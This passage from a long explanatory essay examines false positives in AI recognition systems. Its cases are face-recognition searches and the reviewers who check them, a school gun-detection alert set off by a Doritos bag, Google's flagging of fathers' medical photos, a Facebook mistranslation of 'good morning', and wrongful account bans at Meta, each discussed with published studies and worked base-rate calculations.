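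The protection is also weaker in a large gallery. Among 167 random faces there may be no close lookalike, so a little blur pushes every stranger's score below the threshold. Among millions of faces, the closest stranger starts with a much higher score, and the image must be far more degraded before that score falls below the threshold. Cuellar and colleagues did not vary the size of their gallery, so a police force that searches a whole state should not take reassurance from their finding.

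People can also defeat a threshold by editing the picture. The same paper mentions a police officer who pasted facial features from sharp photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching with it. The edited picture may well produce higher scores, but the added detail comes from other people's faces.

Detroit's search for the thief it mistook for Robert Williams probably returned a ranked list of a set length. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, report that the two algorithms returned 243 candidates each. Exactly the same number of faces is unlikely to have passed a threshold in both, so the system was presumably set to return that many. The 49 million photographs in the gallery also included Williams's current driving-licence photograph, but only his expired one appeared on either list. If he had been listed because his face closely resembled the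 thief's, one might expect both photographs to appear, so something particular to the older one, such as its lighting or his age at the time, was probably a large part of the reason.

### Five pixels between the pupils

Merino and colleagues also tested whether people can do better than the software. They paired sharp mugshots with shrunken ones and asked 100 untrained students and university staff whether each pair showed the same person. The participants had 15 seconds per pair and could answer yes, probably yes, unsure, probably not or no. Half of the 320 pairs showed the same person. The researchers had picked difficult pairs, in which ArcFace scored strangers as similar or pictures of the same person as dissimilar. They ran ArcFace on the same pairs, with a threshold at which it normally accepts one in 10,000 pairs of strangers as a match.

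| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The participants' accuracy fell by almost half, but their certainty hardly changed. They also answered faster at lower resolution, taking about 4.5 seconds at 5 pixels and 5.8 seconds at 30.

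The researchers appear to have counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the 35.9% does not quite mean that people did worse than a coin toss. The certainty figure can be used to correct for this. It counts a plain yes or no as 1, a "probably" as a half and "unsure" as 0, so 70.7% means that people gave an answer other than "unsure" at least 70.7% of the time. If 35.9% of all answers at 5 pixels were right, then at most 51% of the answers other than "unsure" were right (0.359 / 0.707). The same calculation for 10 pixels gives at most 66%. People were therefore guessing at 5 pixels, but may still have been picking up a little information at 10.

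ArcFace did far better than people down to 10 pixels. This is well below the 64 pixels in the forensic guidance that Dillon's lawyers quote, but the guidance has to allow for more than low resolution. The people in this test's mugshots faced the camera in even light, and the software only had to compare each picture with one other. At 5 pixels it failed, accepting 21 of the 32 pairs of strangers and only 6 of the 32 genuine pairs.

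That result conflicts with the results for synthetic faces, where heavy damage generally made false positives rarer at a fixed threshold. One reason may be that Merino and colleagues selected pairs of strangers whom the software already rated as similar. Another may be that they smoothed the tiny images when enlarging them, while Cuellar and colleagues left visible blocks. Whatever the cause, a high threshold does not reliably prevent false positives when almost none of the face is left in the image.

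Unreadable faces might plausibly score as similar to one another. Face recognition software produces a template even from a picture with nothing in it to identify a person. A face with five pixels between the pupils still has a skin tone, a hairline and a rough outline, which many people share. If face templates also drift towards a constant on strange inputs, as the network outputs in the first section often did, unreadable pictures of different people would have nearly the same template and match one another. None of these experiments tests that idea, because each compares a damaged picture with a sharp one. If it is right, it would matter most for galleries that contain poor photographs.

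### Choosing from a list

A police reviewer usually has to decide whether any face on a list of lookalikes is the right one, which is harder than comparing two pictures.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people check face-search results, using real Australian passport photographs. Commercial software searched more than a million of them and returned the eight faces closest to the person being searched for. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of that person. The 24 passport staff tested, who reviewed such lists as part of their work, were right 48.1% of the time, and students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. The staff's years of service made no difference to their accuracy.

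In benchmark tests, the software that produced the lists ranks the right person in its top eight about 90% of the time. If reviewers then get half the lists wrong, the whole system is about half as accurate as the benchmark suggests. The photographs in this test were good, but many were years apart, and two thirds of the people in them were children, teenagers or young adults, who are harder to match. But age gaps are only part of the problem. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared a photograph with a person standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

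The most relevant trials for someone in Dillon's position are those in which everyone on the list is innocent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested only trials of this kind. The researchers took pictures of suspects from real surveillance footage and used an image search to find three similar-looking people for each. They told 149 online participants that face-recognition software had proposed these three as possible matches. Participants could choose one of the three or "none of them", and 74% chose an innocent man.

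The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the faces with higher scores as more similar. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average similarity rating was 4.21 for the man with the 98, 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. But the scores did not change whom people picked. Among those who chose somebody, 34.5% chose the man with the highest score and 33.6% the man with the lowest.

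In a second task, the random information was biographical, and this time it did affect the choice. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51.2% picked the man with previous convictions for similar crimes, 22.6% picked the one who had served in the coast guard, and 26.2% picked the one described as being in prison at the time of the crime. A reviewer who sees a mugshot already knows that the person has been arrested before, so this kind of influence may be hard to remove from a real search.

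The study has several weaknesses. Only 21 participants met the planned standard on the attention check, but the researchers kept the others in the analysis. The men in the first task were white and those in the second were Black, so race could explain part of the difference between scores and biographies. No group saw the same faces without being told that software had proposed them, so it is unclear how many of the 74% trusted the software to have found the right man and how many misjudged the faces. Still, better scores would not have helped the people who chose an innocent man regardless of his score.

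### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the influence of a machine's answer more directly. They had 376 volunteers compare pairs of faces on paper. Most received booklets that labelled each pair "same person" or "different people", and they took the label to be an earlier decision by a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" in half of these booklets and "different people" in the other half.

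Volunteers wrongly judged two strangers to be the same person 25% of the time when the label was "same person", 17% when it was "different people", and 19% when there was no label. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same", but did not measurably affect how well they could tell faces apart. It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person.

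These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reviewer adds to a face search. In the previous section's example, a top-ranked face belonged to the culprit in 40% of searches, or in 9% if the probe was bad. A volunteer who saw the label "same person" agreed 72% of the time when it was true and 25% when it was false. If a reviewer with those rates confirms a match from the bad probe, the chance that it is right becomes

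$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.72}{0.09 \times 0.72 + 0.91 \times 0.25} \approx 0.22$$

Nearly four in five of the confirmed matches would still be wrong. With the better probe, confirmation raises the chance that a match is correct from 40% to 66%. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume the reviewer judges a bad picture as well as the volunteers judged clear ones.

Reviewers could still be useful if they caught the software's most obvious mistakes. Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested this in five experiments with members of the public, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants first judged whether pairs of faces matched without help, and were right about three quarters of the time. They then judged more pairs with advice from a simulated system. The advice came from a real network, but the network had made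 no errors on these photographs, so the researchers reversed some of its answers.

In the first experiment the advice was right for 97.6% of the pairs, and the participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but they would have done much better by copying every answer. Across the experiments, people with good advice scored 81% to 87%, while the systems alone scored 90.5% to 97.6%. People overruled many correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. Adding a similarity score to the advice made no measurable difference.

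In the last experiment, one version of the system made all its errors on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants did not do better than the system, and their average accuracy on those pairs fell. Carragher and Hancock had expected them to catch the errors and outperform it.

However, when the system was right only 55% of the time, its advice did not lower people's accuracy, even if the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" trials. Participants seem to have noticed that the system was unreliable in general without being able to tell which of its answers were wrong. A police officer who handles an occasional face search has less chance to notice that a system is unreliable, because it can take months before anyone finds out that a match was false. The experiments used good photographs and lay people who had little at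 stake. An officer might take more care, but extra care can't restore the detail missing from a blurred probe.

### Specialists and other forensic methods

The 2015 passport study also tested seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their working day comparing faces in detail. They were right 69.1% of the time, about 20 percentage points more than their colleagues. They missed the right person just as often but were less likely to choose a wrong one, the error that leads to false arrests. Seven people is a small sample, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural ability explained the difference.

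Expertise may help least when the picture is poor. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test by Norell and others, in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with stills from surveillance footage. The experts were 94% to 99% accurate on the best stills and 45% to 54% accurate on the worst. They also became less certain as the quality fell, an advantage over the students and staff whose certainty stayed above 70% at every resolution. An expert may therefore be more useful for rejecting a poor picture than for identifying the person in it. But noticing the problem is not enough. In the Detroit search, the analyst recorded that the picture of the thief was poor and still reported several features that were "consistent" with Williams.

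The order of a list also affects professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment by Dror and others, who shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless argue that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even with the worst images, and that police should regard it as a valuable tool if it is validated and regulated. They cite false-positive rates of 0.0001% for face recognition, 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and 1.01% for firearm comparison, with miss rates of 0.06%, 7.5% and 0.37% respectively. They acknowledge that the face-recognition figures come from good photographs and that the studies behind the comparison have been criticized for their methods.

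The figures also describe a single comparison between two faces. A false-positive rate of 0.0001% is one in a million, the rate that produced about 38 innocent matches in the previous section's calculation for Florida's gallery. The figures therefore favour face recognition most clearly when police have a good picture of the culprit and already suspect someone for other reasons. They are much weaker evidence for searching a whole state's gallery with a bad picture.

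In practice, the person who reviews the results is often not a specialist. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

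## The school gun alert that was cancelled but still brought armed police

The people who check face searches often have little training and sometimes work from a picture that nobody could judge reliably. The human check worked much better at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, but it did not prevent harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, software that looks for guns in security-camera video raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student holding a bag of Doritos. Trained reviewers decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police arrived seventeen minutes later, and officers with drawn guns handcuffed him.

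### Nineteen minutes

Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives the official timeline.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert, the company that supplies the detector | Issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official who works with schools | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
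| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, who called the local police precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer | Arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

A resource officer is a police officer assigned to a school. Under the school system's procedure, the police receive only alerts that the reviewers have validated, so this one should have ended at 7:06.

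In November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which, as in Robert Dillon's case, gives one side's account. According to the complaint, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They made all four kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

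Police body-camera video shows that the officers then gathered around the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon (WMAR-2 News, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*). They might have approached the boys differently if they had studied the picture on the way.

### How software finds a gun in ordinary video

Omnilert's software uses schools' existing security cameras. It searches individual frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Detectors of this kind typically score each region of a frame that might contain the target object and trigger an alert if a score is above a threshold. Unlike the tree app, a gun detector can return nothing, as it does for nearly every frame.

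A pistol several metres from a camera may fill only a small part of the picture, and fingers may cover some of the gun. A detector trained on such pictures can learn to rely on the gun's surroundings, including the position of the hand, as well as its shape. The sun had set at Kenwood about forty minutes before the alert. In poor light, a camera either exposes each frame for longer, which blurs a moving hand, or amplifies the signal, which adds noise. A crumpled foil bag has no fixed outline and can reflect lamplight much as metal does.

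An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun, but declined to share the image, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who had seen the image, said the object looked like a bag of chips. He described his pose to a television station as "two hands and one finger out", according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

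Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and placed less weight on the bag. Its report, as quoted by The Banner, attributed the alert to how the student moved and angled his hand. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek article produced with an AI assistant, writes that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflectiveness. The explanations are compatible, since a shiny object in a hand held like that could look more like a pistol than the bag or the hand would alone.

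However, it is hard to know why a neural network gave a particular score. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to rerun the software on edited copies of the image, one without the bag and another with the hand in a different position. Unless the investigators ran a similar test, their finding is better evidence of what the image showed than of what caused the alert.

### Unfamiliar input or ordinary false alarm

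The image was probably somewhat degraded, but it was still clear enough to show that there was no gun. The reviewers saw this within two minutes, and the officers later came to much the same view. Dillon's case was different because the people checking the match had only poor pictures, which could not have established who the man was.

A student with a snack is an ordinary sight on a school camera, but the image would still have been out-of-distribution for the software if the training data had no pictures of people holding crumpled foil bags at night. Nobody outside the company can check this without the training data. The simpler explanation is an ordinary false alarm, in which a familiar kind of scene happened to score above the threshold.

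The score itself probably reflects a subtler distribution shift. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the civil rights organisation representing the students, alleges that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. Suppose that the developers had calibrated the score perfectly on test pictures, half of which showed guns. A picture scored at 90% would then be nine times as likely to come from the half with guns as from the half without. Now suppose that in a school only one in 10,000 of the objects the software examines is a gun. The chance that an object scored at 90% is a gun becomes

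$$\frac{9 \times 1}{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.0009$$

or less than one in a thousand. Every picture in this example could be sharp and of a familiar kind. Only the proportion showing guns has changed, and that is enough to make the 90% meaningless as a probability. Omnilert has not published how it produces its scores, so the numbers are only an illustration, but any detector tested mainly on pictures of guns will have this problem in a school.

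### Seven thousand cameras

Baltimore County connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras (9,500, according to the inspector general). In 2023, Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described this as the country's largest deployment of its kind. If the software examines one frame per second from each of 7,000 cameras, all day, the total is

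$$7{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \approx 605{,}000{,}000 \text{ frames a day}$$

If the software is wrong about only one frame in a hundred million, it will still raise about six false alarms a day, or 2,200 a year. If the cameras also film five real guns a year and the software detects all of them, about one alert in 440 is real. In practice, errors would come in bursts, because somebody who holds a bag for ten seconds appears in ten frames, but most alerts would still be false if those frames were grouped into single alerts.

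The actual numbers seem to be of a similar order. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Five thousand over eighteen months would be only about one alert per camera every two years, but someone would still have to review them all.

Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring staff, who see the images before the schools do, filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required notifying the police. The figures are also hard to reconcile with a calibrated 90% confidence score, unless alerts with scores that high were very rare.

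The lawsuit presents the second figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this is an overstatement, because some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Engineers also use "false-positive rate" for the share of harmless scenes that set off an alarm, which must be tiny here. That share is a better measure of the software, while a school can use the share of alerts that are false to judge how much work its reviewers will have.

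Walk-through scanners have a much higher error rate per person than cameras. Parker and Pryce's *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* reports that, during a trial in New York subway stations, scanners made by Evolv produced 118 false alarms in about 3,000 searches, or about 4%, and found twelve knives and no guns. But a guard beside the scanner can look in the bag immediately, so most of these mistakes should take a minute or so to resolve. A false alarm from a camera can be far more serious if the first person to check it on the spot is an armed police officer.

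Omnilert or its customers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more guns than it already does. In January 2025, an Omnilert system failed to detect the handgun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. A student injured there has sued the company, alleging that it did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the detector.

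### The cancellation and the principal

Since nearly all alerts are false, the safety of the system depends on what happens to alerts after review. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only three took part in cancelling it. The school system says principals and other staff receive notifications "for awareness purposes", but a principal who sees what looks like a gunman outside her school will probably feel she has to act. The proper procedure may also have been unclear. The Banner's first report, reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, said that Smith "followed protocol" by alerting the resource officer. In a later update, the school system told administrators to take such concerns to its central office.

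According to the inspector general's report, Smith opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. She could have missed the cancellation because a user zooming in on the student's hand on a phone might overlook the text message announcing it. Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds. The lawsuit alleges that she reported the alert without verifying that it was still active. Both accounts could be true if she tried to reach safety staff, failed, and reported the alert anyway.

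This is not a clear case of automation bias, because there is no good evidence that Smith saw the reviewers' decision and trusted the software over it. As far as she knew, the alert was still open. Looking closely at the picture, as a careful person should, made the correction easier to miss.

The cancellation was a new message, so the original alert remained as convincing as before. A safer design would change the alert itself, so that anyone who followed the link at 7:17 saw "cancelled" across the image at every level of zoom. Even that might not have been enough. The Lawyers' Committee's case summary, *Omnilert*, alleges that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot, which would not have changed when the alert was updated.

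The alert reached the responding officers as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Information was also lost in Kimberlee Williams's case, where detectives learned that somebody had "recognized" her but not that the recognition came from software. At Kenwood, the police department had helped to cancel the alert, but according to the complaint, the officers it sent had not seen the cancellation.

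The Lawyers' Committee proposes logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. It also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and the designated reviewers to agree before anybody overrides a cancellation. These measures seem well suited to what went wrong, because they would work even if a principal missed a message. (A later section discusses rules on human verification more generally.)

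Schools could also wait to notify principals until the reviewers have decided. At Kenwood this would have taken two minutes and prevented the incident. In a real shooting, though, a principal could use those two minutes to lock the doors. Schools could keep that time by sending the alert immediately and marking it as unreviewed, provided the principal could not mistake it for a confirmed threat.

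### The defence and the changes

Omnilert told CNN that it regretted the incident but that "the process functioned as intended". The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do" by flagging something for people to examine. These statements fairly describe the two minutes up to 7:06, although Omnilert's staff had already passed on an image that the schools' reviewers quickly rejected. They do not cover the notifications, which are part of the same product and, according to the inspector general, made the cancellation easy to miss. The county police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time."

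Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that the later actions of school officials and police "don't necessarily erase" any negligence by Omnilert. Eberhart (2026) explains in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* that the students' lawyers will still have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether racial bias had played a part. Allen and the three friends are Black. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias" because it analyzes objects, not race or gender. But a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, and investigators would need error rates for each group to rule this out. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have called the authorities about white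 students. Investigators could not answer that by testing the software.

The school system responded mainly with training. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded resource officers of the procedure after school hours. The inspector general could not verify that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance records. The report recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system said it would adopt these recommendations. Switching to the app is probably the most useful change, because it does not rely on a frightened person remembering a rule. There are thousands of alerts to cancel, so missing even one cancellation in a thousand would create several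 chances for another armed response.

On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved students to a supervised area while officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* and the AI Incident Database's *Parkville High School* entry. It is unclear whether reviewers had validated this alert. If they had, there was no cancellation, so better delivery of cancellations would not have helped.

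## Content moderation: a parent's medical photograph and a mistranslated greeting

The reviewers at Kenwood could cancel the alert because the picture was clear enough to show that there was no gun. Reviewers at technology companies sometimes have a sharp photograph that doesn't show what they need to know, such as why it was taken. In February 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that two fathers had taken of their sons' genitals for a doctor. Google closed both accounts and reported the men, and kept the accounts closed after the police had cleared them. Kashmir Hill described both cases in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (The New York Times, 2022).

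### Two fathers and their doctors

On a Friday night during the pandemic, Mark, a father in San Francisco who gave only his first name, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and hurting. His wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for photographs in advance. Mark took them with an Android phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account for "harmful content". The day after that, much the same thing happened in Houston to a man named Cassio, whose son's paediatrician had also asked for pictures.

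Mark filled in a form to request a review and explained the infection. Google refused a few days later without giving a reason. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the security codes for his accounts with other companies.

### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Companies search for child abuse images in two ways. The older method, fingerprint matching, became widespread after Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009. PhotoDNA converts an image into a digital code designed to change very little when the image is slightly altered. The company then compares that code with a database of codes from images that people have already identified as abuse. Finding another copy of a picture is much easier than finding the same person in a different picture, as a face search does.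 Matching can still go wrong if somebody has added an innocent picture to the database, or if two different pictures happen to have similar codes. But an unusual kind of innocent picture is no more likely to match than any other. Mark had only just taken his photographs, so the database could not have contained a copy.

For the same reason, fingerprints cannot find abuse that nobody has identified yet. In 2018 Google developed a classifier that could, and offered it to other companies, including Facebook. The classifier looks for features that distinguish abusive pictures from others in its training data. A close-up of a child's genitals has many of those features whatever the reason for taking it. Mark's pictures may also have been out-of-distribution, if the training data included few that parents had taken for doctors.

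More medical examples would have helped only up to a point, because a parent and an abuser could take exactly the same picture. Mark's photographs were innocent because a nurse had asked for them, and the images did not show her request. Suppose 30% of the pictures that look like his are medical and the rest show abuse. The best any classifier could do from the image alone is give each one a 70% score for abuse, which would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate the families from the abusers.

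### From the flag to the police

According to The New York Times, a human moderator would have looked at the photographs before Google acted, to confirm that they met the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. The moderator had no more information than the software did. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that the company had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would understand medical conditions they might see. She said the reviewers had found no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. But Mark had noticed swelling, which is hard to judge in a picture of an unfamiliar child, and parents send doctors photographs because they don't know what is wrong. The moderator may also have leaned towards confirming the flag, as volunteers did with labelled pairs of faces. Hill, who saw the photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

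When Google confirms a flag of this kind, it locks the account, searches it for similar material and, as federal law requires, reports the user to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The search of Mark's account turned up a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. Lilley mentioned both the video and the absence of a rash when she explained Google's position.

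A search like this will often find something. Suppose that a stranger would find one in 10,000 of an innocent family's pictures suspicious, and that the account holds 20,000 of them. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

The more pictures an account stores, the more likely it is that some will be wrongly flagged, just as a larger gallery makes false matches more likely in a face search. A second suspicious item from an account used for more than a decade is therefore weak evidence that the first is a real violation.

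The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his messages, location history and internet searches. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December, ten months after it began. In Houston, a detective asked Cassio to come to the station and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician.

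Those messages were corroboration, since they would have existed even if no software had flagged the pictures. Google could have asked for the same kind of evidence when the fathers appealed. Mark sent Google the police report, and the company refused him again. In August 2022 a spokesperson said Google stood by both decisions.

A company's rules may be stricter than criminal law, so finding that no crime occurred does not by itself prove that Google broke its own policy. A support representative told Cassio that sending the pictures to his wife violated the terms of the chat service. But Google's moderators are supposed to apply the federal definition, and Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images fall outside it.

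### The cost of missing a case

Companies have strong reasons to act on uncertain flags. In 2021 the CyberTipline told authorities about more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That count wrongly includes the sons of Mark and Cassio, but it presumably also includes many abused children whom fingerprint matching could not have found. Some abuse imagery still gets through. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 advertisements containing it on Facebook and Instagram this year, some made from photographs of real children.

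If *p* is the chance that a flagged picture shows abuse, acting on the flag does more good than harm on average when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where the two *C*s are the costs of a false accusation and a missed case. If missing a case is 99 times as bad, a company should act on anything above 1%. Close to that threshold, nearly all the flags are false. A company that sets a low threshold for good reasons therefore also has good reason to doubt each individual flag.

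The right threshold also depends on the action. Blocking a picture and locking an account for a few days do fairly little harm to an innocent parent, so even a weak flag can justify both. Permanent closure does far more harm, and it adds little protection if the account is already locked and the police have the report. A company could therefore lock accounts quickly but wait for other evidence before closing them permanently.

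Acting too slowly also harms people. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined an Instagram account that had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban that followed but criticised the delay.

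### "Good morning" as a threat

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him; the other details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

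Facebook had announced two months earlier that it had moved to neural machine translation, according to IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*. Such a system produces a translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step a softmax function, like the one in the tree app, divides 100% among all the words in the vocabulary. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

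$$p(\text{translation}) = p(\text{word}_1) \times p(\text{word}_2 \mid \text{word}_1) \times \dots$$

Suppose the system gives "attack" a probability of 40% as the first word and "good" 35%. It then gives "them" 95% after "attack" and "morning" 98% after "good", so "attack them" has a probability of 38% and "good morning" 34%. The software displays only "attack them", which looks the same to the reader as it would at 99%. These numbers are invented, and the real system may have given its mistranslation a much higher probability.

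The translation reads smoothly because the system learned from sentences written by people to choose each word to fit the ones before it. Older translation software worked phrase by phrase, and when it failed it often scrambled the grammar or left a word untranslated, so readers could tell that something had gone wrong. Translation has improved greatly since 2017, so errors are rarer and readers have less reason to look for them.

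The cause of the mistranslation is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* quotes Haaretz, which was told by Arabic speakers that the transliteration Facebook used was not a real word but resembled the verb "to hurt". Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* calls this explanation puzzling. Everyday spoken Arabic differs from the formal written language and has no standard spelling, while translation systems have tended to learn mostly from formal text. A casual greeting could easily have been unfamiliar to the software, and such a short post offered little context to correct the error.

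No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to Haaretz. The photograph showed the man leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, writes that the officers thought he was planning an attack. The words "attack them" may have made the bulldozer look like a weapon, so the photograph seemed to support the translation. The Hebrew and English versions did not independently confirm each other either, because the same company's software produced both. Unlike Mark's moderators, who could not have found the nurse's request in his photographs, the police had everything they needed in the post, and an Arabic speaker could have corrected the mistake in seconds.

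It is hard to find out how often moderation software makes mistakes in dialects and less-served languages. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains. The largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language, so they don't have to report one for Arabic.

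### Wrongful bans at Meta

Since 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users have described bans that resemble Mark's. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster, often because Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A 21-year-old woman in Texas wondered whether a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops had caused her ban. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. Another woman told Boston 25 News that she suspected a family photograph with her first great-grandchild had caused hers. Meta also closed the accounts of a children's gym in California and restored them only after a television station intervened, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*.

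These are guesses about the cause, because Meta did not tell the women which post led to the ban. Some bans have other explanations. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

Human review did not always help. A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, appealed in May 2025 against an Instagram ban for child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

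Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would judge more accounts and handle appeals, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). It later laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done this work. Meta says the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the newspaper had asked about. If staff were wrong about ten removals in a hundred, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave nearly nine. Similar software may also repeat the first error on appeal, unless the user can add information that the software did not have.

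The Oversight Board received more than 750 valid public comments on its case about the banned Instagram account. Many came from people who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material, and many said they had been unable to appeal. The Board cannot take up their cases because its charter does not let users appeal to it about closed accounts. It asks companies to let users give written reasons when they appeal and to prioritise human review of borderline cases. Written reasons would let a parent mention the doctor, but Mark had already done that and Google did not accept his explanation.

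### What reversal rates measure

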